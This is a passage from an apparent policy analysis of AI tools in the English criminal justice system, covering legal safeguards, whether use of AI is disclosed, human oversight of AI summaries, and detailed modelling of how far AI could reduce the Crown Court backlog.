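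No statute deals expressly with AI in criminal proceedings, according to the AI Justice Atlas' *United Kingdom*, though general laws on data protection, equality and police evidence may still limit its use. The Data Protection Act 2018 gives people extra protection when a computer makes a significant decision about them without "meaningful human involvement", a test that Parliament added in 2025. A prosecutor who considers an AI summary before deciding to charge would probably pass that test, but one who approves AI decisions without reading anything might not. The law therefore offers some protection against automatic approval, but little against a summary that leaves out key information.

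| Safeguard | Who it covers | Main requirement | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection law | Police, CPS and other public bodies | Extra protection if no person is meaningfully involved in a significant decision | Yes, by statute |
| Lawyers' professional duties | Prosecution and defence lawyers | Accurate material, even if AI drafted it | Yes; courts and regulators enforce them |
| Judicial AI guidance | Judges, magistrates and their staff | Read the underlying documents | No, it is guidance |
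| Judges' position statement | Judges and the bodies that supply their tools | Verify every output and use approved tools | No, it is policy |
| Improvement Group's principles | The agencies in the group | AI assists people and does not replace them | No, they are an agreement |

Non-binding rules can change behaviour because judges take guidance from senior colleagues seriously. But a defendant could not overturn a conviction merely by showing that a judge had relied on a summary, because the Court of Appeal would ask whether the conviction was unsafe.

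### Would the defence know?

Prosecutors have no general duty to tell the defence that they used AI. Under the judges' guidance, judges don't usually have to describe how they prepared a judgment, and lawyers who use AI responsibly don't usually have to mention it, although this depends on the context.

Civil courts are moving towards more openness about AI in some areas. The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure, consulted on AI in court documents between February and April 2026. For documents setting out a party's case, it proposed relying on a named lawyer to take professional responsibility, according to Birmingham Law Society's *BLS Legal Tech Committee Response to CJC The Use of AI* (2026). The council has since recommended transparency for expert witnesses, and in November a judge told experts to be open about their use of AI, according to So's *UK judge instructs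 expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (2026). The distinction makes sense because an opponent can check a legal argument by reading it, but may need to know how an expert reached a conclusion.

Ordinary disclosure in a criminal case might reveal that AI had drafted a statement or searched the unused material, but it would not show that the prosecutor had read only a summary before charging the suspect.

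*Response from Temitope Lawal and Marion Oswald*, a submission to Leveson for PROBabLE Futures, suggested a transparency obligation for important steps in criminal procedure that involve AI. A modest version would be one line in the charging record listing the witness statements the prosecutor had read in full. It would take seconds to write, and the defence would know where to look for mistakes.

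### The critics and the replies to them

Lawal and Oswald accept that AI could make the courts more efficient, but they object to treating speed as the main measure of success. Checking AI output takes skilled people, whom the courts may not have. They also consider the savings uncertain, citing a 2024 study in which AI did not substantially reduce the time police spent writing reports.

They want judges to settle questions about the reliability of AI-generated evidence before trial, without the jury present. They also want independent oversight, for instance by ethics committees with varied membership. The judges' new steering group partly meets this demand, because it will consider legal and ethical problems before a tool is used. But the lead judge for AI chairs the group, so it isn't independent of the people who will use the tools, and it isn't responsible for tools that police and prosecutors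 buy.

Sargeant's objection concerns the rule on human decisions. In July 2026 she reported that official policy treats human oversight as the main safeguard, but she found no evaluation of a tool in use in the UK that examined whether the oversight was "effective, calibrated, or sustainable in practice". *Impact of AI on people seeking justice "not being measured"* (Jones, 2026) reports that only seven of the 45 tools Sargeant identified had any public evaluation data. Sargeant expected her findings to apply to criminal justice too, though her review did not cover it.

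The Ministry of Justice says it will first test new Crown Court technology in "highly controlled environments". These trials should catch tools that make frequent mistakes, but they may not show how carefully a prosecutor reads her 200th summary after 199 good ones. The CPS could test this by giving prosecutors practice files whose summaries each leave out one important fact, and repeating the exercise six months later. If fewer prosecutors noticed the omissions the second time, their oversight would be weakening.

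Lord Reed, then the outgoing President of the Supreme Court, warned that AI could threaten public trust in the courts, Szaniszlo reports. Keeping a human in charge seems to reassure people. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 7,651 participants, who tended to see decisions by machines as less fair than decisions by people. The difference shrank when a human considered an algorithm's recommendation but kept the final say.

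This is encouraging, but it makes Lord Reed's worry more serious. A judge's or prosecutor's name on a decision may reassure people even though they don't know how much that person read. If people later learned that nobody had read the statement about the key, the courts could lose more trust than if they had been open about using AI from the start.

### Tired people make mistakes too

A fair test compares AI with the people now doing the work, not with an ideal prosecutor who has unlimited time. In Los Angeles, staff had about four minutes for each debt case, which averaged 55 pages. Worledge and colleagues checked 188 cases in which the court had ruled for the creditor. In 4% of them, defects should have prevented the judgment, and in another 10% the creditor should have received less. The court had rejected none of a random sample of 92 requests, although six had defects serious enough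 to require rejection.

English prosecutors are under pressure too. Inspectors found that prosecutors had missed at least one necessary action in 71% of cases. A tool that identified even half of these omissions could prevent a good deal of injustice, even if it made some mistakes.

Judges also make errors unrelated to tiredness. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to repeat an experiment in which 31 American federal judges had decided a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. The judges were swayed by whether the defendant seemed sympathetic, which was legally irrelevant. GPT-4o ignored this and applied precedent correctly. In the experiment behind a follow-up paper, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), judges ignored sympathy but still paid little attention to the law.

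That is a reason to use AI to check a judge's legal reasoning, but a much weaker reason to let it assess people. When sentencing, an English judge has to consider remorse, hardship and the chance of reform, and some sympathy may be appropriate. A simulated appeal also does not test whether the model would have noticed the key, because the researchers had already chosen the facts.

Delay is itself an injustice, as Leveson argues. If careful reading adds two months to a case, a defendant in custody may spend those months in prison for something he didn't do, and a witness may forget what she saw. A rule that made prosecutors read every page of every phone download would be impossible to follow and would hurt the people it was meant to protect.

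But the neighbour's statement is three pages long and takes about six minutes to read. Most of AI's potential time savings are in phone downloads and bank records that nobody can read in full. The CPS could therefore require prosecutors to read the main witness statements and the suspect's account themselves before looking at any AI summary, and use AI to search the rest. They would then find the reference to the key in the neighbour's statement, though they would still miss some things in the phone data.

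## How much of the backlog could AI clear?

AI on its own would probably clear only a small part of the backlog. But in 2026 the Crown Court has completed about as many cases as it has received, so a few hundred extra completions every three months could determine whether the backlog grows or shrinks.

### The latest figures

According to the Ministry of Justice's *Courts data* (2026), the Crown Court received 28,234 cases between April and June 2026 and completed 27,837, which was 397 fewer than it received. On 30 June it had 80,829 open cases, up from 38,341 at the end of 2019.

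Subtracting completed cases from new ones only approximates the change in the backlog, because the ministry counts open cases separately. That count rose by 768 over the same three months, from the 80,061 that the Bar Council quotes for the end of March. The two methods agree better over a full year. In 2025 the court received 6,203 more cases than it completed, and the open caseload rose by 5,990.

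The gap between receipts and completions shrank from an average of about 1,550 cases a quarter in 2025 to 397 because fewer cases arrived. Completions also fell slightly, from an average of about 28,600 a quarter to 27,837. If receipts returned to their 2025 average and completions stayed at 27,837, the backlog would grow by about 2,300 cases a quarter.

The Ministry of Justice's *Criminal court statistics quarterly* (2026) reports that the median age of open cases rose by 23 days, or 14%, during 2025, which implies a median of roughly 190 days. The average wait for a Crown Court trial to start is now over a year, and more than 6,000 cases have waited at least two years, according to the ministry's *Criminal Court Reform* factsheet.

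### What 5% more completions would do

If AI helped the Crown Court complete 5% more cases, the court would complete about 1,392 more a quarter. If the same number of cases kept arriving, the backlog would fall by 995 a quarter instead of growing by 397. Returning to the 2019 level means removing about 42,500 cases, which would take nearly 11 years at that rate. If the backlog is growing by 768 a quarter rather than 397, as the separate count suggests, it would take 17 years.

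| Extra completions | Change in backlog per quarter | Years to reach the 2019 level | Years if the backlog now grows by 768 a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +397 | Never | Never |
| 1% | +119 | Never | Never |
| 2% | −160 | 66 | Never |
| 5% | −995 | 11 | 17 |
| 10% | −2,387 | 4.5 | 5.3 |

The court would need to complete somewhere between 1.4% and 2.8% more cases to stop the backlog growing. A 5% increase is ambitious but not absurd, since it would only return the court to its 2016 level, when it completed about 120,000 cases with a similar number of sitting days. But trials have become longer since then, for reasons AI can't undo.

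The courts minister, Sarah Sackman, gave a much longer estimate in June 2026, saying that "at this pace" it could take nearly 300 years to return to pre-pandemic levels, Black Country Radio reported. Her figure seems to come from the first quarter of 2026, when the backlog fell by 37 cases. At that rate, removing the excess would take about 280 years. In *Crown Court Backlogs Stabilise* (2026), the Criminal Bar Association welcomed the same fall as the first since 2023 and used it to argue against limiting jury trials.

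Neither side should have relied on the fall in the backlog. The ministry has published three different totals for the end of December 2025, ranging from 80,098 to 80,462, so its revisions were about ten times the size of the fall. In the next quarter the backlog reached a new record. Revisions that large would also undermine any claim that an AI tool had reduced the backlog by a few dozen cases.

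### From a saved minute to a finished case

The average Crown Court case takes around three hours of hearing time, spread over four hearings, according to the Ministry of Justice. The court completes roughly one case per sitting day, so 5% more completions would need only about nine extra minutes of hearing in each courtroom each day. Civil servants reported saving more than that with Copilot, 26 minutes a day, but this was time at a desk, and most of them had jobs unconnected with courtrooms.

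Time that AI saves a prosecutor leads to an extra completed case only if her work was holding up a case and a judge, a courtroom and lawyers are free when it is done. Suppose an AI tool saves her half an hour on a burglary file. If the case was waiting for her, it moves on half an hour sooner, but it then joins a queue for a trial more than a year away, where half an hour makes no difference. She may spend the time on another file, but that case joins the same queue.

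Staff time has little to do with court time. The CPS claims to have saved 3.4 million hours of staff time in 2025-26, ten times the roughly 340,000 hours taken by all the hearings in Crown Court cases completed in 2025. Yet the number of cases completed in 2025 was just 0.2% higher than in 2024, and it has not risen since.

Saving judges' time is more promising, because the supply of judges limits how many days the court can sit. If an AI assistant finds the right passage during a legal argument, the jury may come back 20 minutes earlier. Barristers are scarce too, but AI helps less there, because a barrister who prepares her case in half the time can still attend only one hearing at a time.

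The most valuable savings would come from ending cases without a trial. Jury trials make up 12% of completed cases but take 64% of hearing time. Each takes about 16 hours, compared with just over an hour for other cases. If a tool prompted a prosecutor to ask about a key mentioned in a neighbour's statement, and she dropped the burglary charge before it reached the Crown Court, the court would have time for about a dozen shorter hearings. A guilty defendant who saw strong evidence early and pleaded guilty would free a similar amount of time. None of the Copilot trials measured savings of this kind.

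### Which ineffective trials could AI prevent?

A quarter of Crown Court trials were ineffective in 2025, as they were again between April and June 2026. In 2018 the figure was 14%. (Part I's lower figure of 16% for 2024 probably comes from dividing by a larger total, including trials that courts removed from the list before the day.)

The ministry's factsheet attributes 1,123 of the 7,606 ineffective trials in 2024, or 15%, to an advocate who could not attend. It gives no figures for other causes, so the last column of this table is a judgement about what the tools could do.

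| Cause | Number | Could AI reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| No advocate available | 1,123 in 2024 | Somewhat, by predicting that another trial will overrun, but it can't supply a barrister |
| Prosecution or defence not ready | Not in the factsheet | Yes, if a tool finds missing material weeks earlier |
| Too many trials listed for the courtrooms | Not in the factsheet | Yes, if forecasts help courts overbook more sensibly |
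| Defendant not brought from prison on time | Not in the factsheet | Very little; it needs vans, staff and better communication |
| Witness ill or unwilling | Not in the factsheet | Hardly at all, except by shortening the wait |
| No interpreter | 618 in 2023, according to Counsel | No, because Leveson would keep AI interpreting out of trials |

The backlog is growing by 397 cases a quarter. To stop that growth solely by preventing ineffective trials, AI would have to prevent about one in five of them, and each one prevented would have to lead to an extra completed case. Many would not. When a court postpones a trial because another is using the courtroom, the judge is already busy, so preventing the postponement spares the witnesses a wasted day but doesn't complete any more cases.

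Other measures would reduce some of the lost time better than AI. Case coordinators, for example, can chase a missing report without any software. A listing tool and a coordinator would also prevent some of the same failures, so adding together the savings claimed for each would count some trials twice.

### How many sitting days is AI worth?

The Crown Court was due to sit 111,250 days in 2025/26, and the ministry assumes that it can reach 117,000 by 2028/29, an increase of 5,750. If AI helped the court complete 5% more cases in the existing days, that would be equivalent to adding about 5,560 days, slightly less than the increase that the ministry already thinks is too small.

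Part I's estimates for 2025/26 imply a larger shortfall, about 13,000 sitting days. To close it, the courts would have had to get through about 12% more work on each day the existing judges could sit. Fewer cases have arrived than that forecast implied, so the backlog has grown more slowly.

Even the table of 5% and 10% gains is too optimistic in one respect, because it treats all cases as equal. The Ministry of Justice's *Crown Court open caseload projections 2025 to 2029* puts the work in the open caseload at about 127,000 sitting days at the start of 2025/26. That is about 1.7 days per case, while the court gets through about one case a day, so the cases piling up are the long ones. If no new cases arrived, the Crown Court would need nearly 14 months to do this work, rather than the eight or so that the ministry estimates by counting cases. Returning the open caseload to its 2019 level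 would take around 70,000 sitting days on top of those needed for new cases.

### What the models leave out

The Ministry of Justice projects much faster growth in the backlog than recent figures show. If the court kept sitting 111,250 days a year, there would be over 130,000 open cases by 2030 and over 200,000 by 2035, according to the factsheet. Even with record investment, the ministry projects 113,000 by 2029 and as many as 174,000 by 2035. To reach 113,000 by March 2029, the backlog would have to grow by nearly 3,000 cases a quarter, but it grew by only 367 in the first half of 2026. The projections may prove right if more police lead to more charges, as the ministry expects, but they are a poor basis for claiming that a particular tool has kept tens of thousands of cases out of the backlog.

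None of this modelling isolates the effect of AI. The factsheet has one projection for extra sitting days plus "efficiencies" and another that adds structural reform. It lists the listing framework, the AI listing tool, case coordinators, video hearings and prison vans that arrive on time as parts of the efficiency programme, but gives no separate saving for any of them. Ministers hope the whole package will bring the backlog down to a sustainable level over the next decade.

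Independent researchers don't estimate AI's effect separately either, but their work helps to show where it might be useful. The Institute for Fiscal Studies' *Productivity in the Crown Court* (2025) found that extra resources had not clearly improved the court's performance. Productivity slumped after the pandemic but, adjusted for more complex cases, had recovered by the end of 2024. The institute concluded that productivity would very likely have to rise above its pre-pandemic level for the government to make serious progress on the backlog.

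*Beyond reasonable doubt?*, a paper by the Institute for Government think tank, blames the backlog mainly on poor productivity. It found that, after adjusting for complexity, the courts received about as much work in 2024 as in 2016. That is a good argument for efficiency measures in general but a weaker one for AI, because the causes the paper lists are shortages of lawyers, poor administration and crumbling buildings, and software can improve only the administration.

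### When faster policing fills the courts

Many of the tools would go to the police and the CPS, whose work determines how many cases the courts receive. If AI lets them charge more people, it could make the backlog worse.

If the courts complete 5% more cases, but police and prosecutors use their own savings to send them 2% more, about 565 extra cases arrive each quarter. The backlog then falls by 430 a quarter instead of 995, and returning to the 2019 level takes 25 years instead of 11. If only the police tools work, the backlog grows by more than 960 a quarter, well over twice as fast as now.

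Charging the same people sooner would do less damage. Charging decisions took 17 days longer in 2024 than in 2019. If AI removed that delay for every case bound for the Crown Court, there would be a one-off increase of about 5,300 cases arriving early, and receipts would then return to normal. Suspects and victims would wait no longer overall, but the official backlog would look worse because more of their wait would come after the charge, when the statistics include it.

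AI could also reduce the number of cases if it helped prosecutors drop weak ones before charge. Leveson hoped that less paperwork would give the police time for more out-of-court resolutions, such as a financial penalty or a rehabilitation programme. He says the use of these resolutions has fallen by 35%. The effect of police AI on the courts therefore depends on what officers do with the time they save. Ministers who expect PoliceAI to save six million hours should plan for officers to spend some of that time on work that leads to more prosecutions.

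### The sums without the jury limits

Before ministers dropped plans for most judge-alone trials, they expected structural reform to save the Crown Court about 27,000 sitting days in 2028/29, nearly 20% of demand. Limiting juries in the Crown Court itself would have accounted for less than half of that saving.

| Reform | Sitting days saved in 2028/29 | Now |
|---|---|---|
| End the defendant's right to choose the Crown Court | 16,000 | Kept |
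| Let magistrates impose sentences of up to 18 months | 8,000 | Kept |
| Bench Division with a judge alone | 5,000 | Dropped |
| Restrict appeals from magistrates' courts | 500 | Kept |
| Judge-alone trials for long, technical fraud cases | 200 | Kept |
| Returning cases and overlaps between the reforms | −3,500 | Likely to change |
| Total, after rounding | 27,000 | Roughly 22,000 |

The last figure is a simple subtraction, not a new official estimate, and the overlaps could raise or lower it. Ministers appear to have kept about four-fifths of the saving. Efficiency measures would have to make the court about 4% more productive to replace the 5,000 days that ministers gave up.

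A small permanent saving can do more than opponents of the judge-alone plan recognised when they dismissed 5,000 days as hardly worth having. The Criminal Bar Association's *Courts and Tribunals Bill* (2026) put the saving at about 3.5% of the Crown Court's workload and said it might shorten a rape complainant's year-long wait by about a week. But a 3.5% rise in completions would be about 970 cases a quarter, enough to turn the present growth in the backlog into a steady fall, and the benefit would build up every year. The same would be true of AI if it could deliver a saving of that size.

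The projected saving of 22,000 days is far from certain. The Institute for Government thought the ministry's approach was sound but questioned its assumptions. The ministry assumed that magistrates would keep 85–95% of trials where the likely sentence was under two years. But after magistrates gained the power in late 2024 to impose sentences of up to 12 months, they passed only around 30% of sentences between six and 12 months, although some of those cases had started under the old rules. The ministry also assumed that an average magistrates' trial would take four hours. Each extra hour would reduce the total saving by more than a percentage point, and trials may take longer when defendants can't get legal aid and have to represent themselves.

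The institute expected the original package to increase the magistrates' workload by 10–15%. Their courts are already falling behind: between April and June 2026 they received 365,357 cases and completed 357,064, leaving 380,230 open. A typical magistrates' case finishes at its first hearing, so an AI tool that forecasts long trials would be of little use there, and preparing the papers correctly before the hearing would help more.

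Lithgow (2026) reports in *Court backlogs will still fall despite jury trials U-turn, Alex Norris says* that Norris still expects backlogs to start falling before the next general election. That is plausible if most of the remaining reforms work, and possible even if AI contributed nothing, since 22,000 days is about four times what a 5% gain from AI would provide.

### Measuring what AI contributed

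If the backlog falls in 2027 or 2028, it will be hard to tell how much AI contributed, because the AI tools are spreading at the same time as other changes. The Crown Court has had no financial limit on its sitting days since April 2026. The listing framework took effect in October, every Crown Court is getting case coordinators, and judges can now hear some cases from hundreds of miles away.

Leveson asked for a specialist team and a clear baseline from the outset. He wanted one senior official, a proposed "Prime Minister's Criminal Justice Adviser" with authority across departments, to be responsible for the evaluation. That matters because the benefits and drawbacks of AI fall on different bodies. A police force could accurately report that a tool saves its officers thousands of hours while HMCTS accurately reports a longer queue.

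For Preston and Isleworth, the baseline must predate February 2026, because the listing pilots were already running by then. It should include how many cases each court received, how many hours it sat, how old its open cases were and why trials were ineffective. Completions alone would not be enough, because a court can raise them by choosing short cases.

A comparison with the previous year would also be misleading. In early 2026, before the listing tool had gone beyond its two pilot courts, the backlog was already falling faster than average in four large regions, according to the Criminal Bar Association. A new tool introduced in one of those regions would have seemed to work even if it had no effect. If HMCTS extends the listing tool nationally, it could choose at random which courts get it first. The courts still waiting would have the same new rules, coordinators and funding, so a lasting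 difference between the two groups would most likely be due to the tool.
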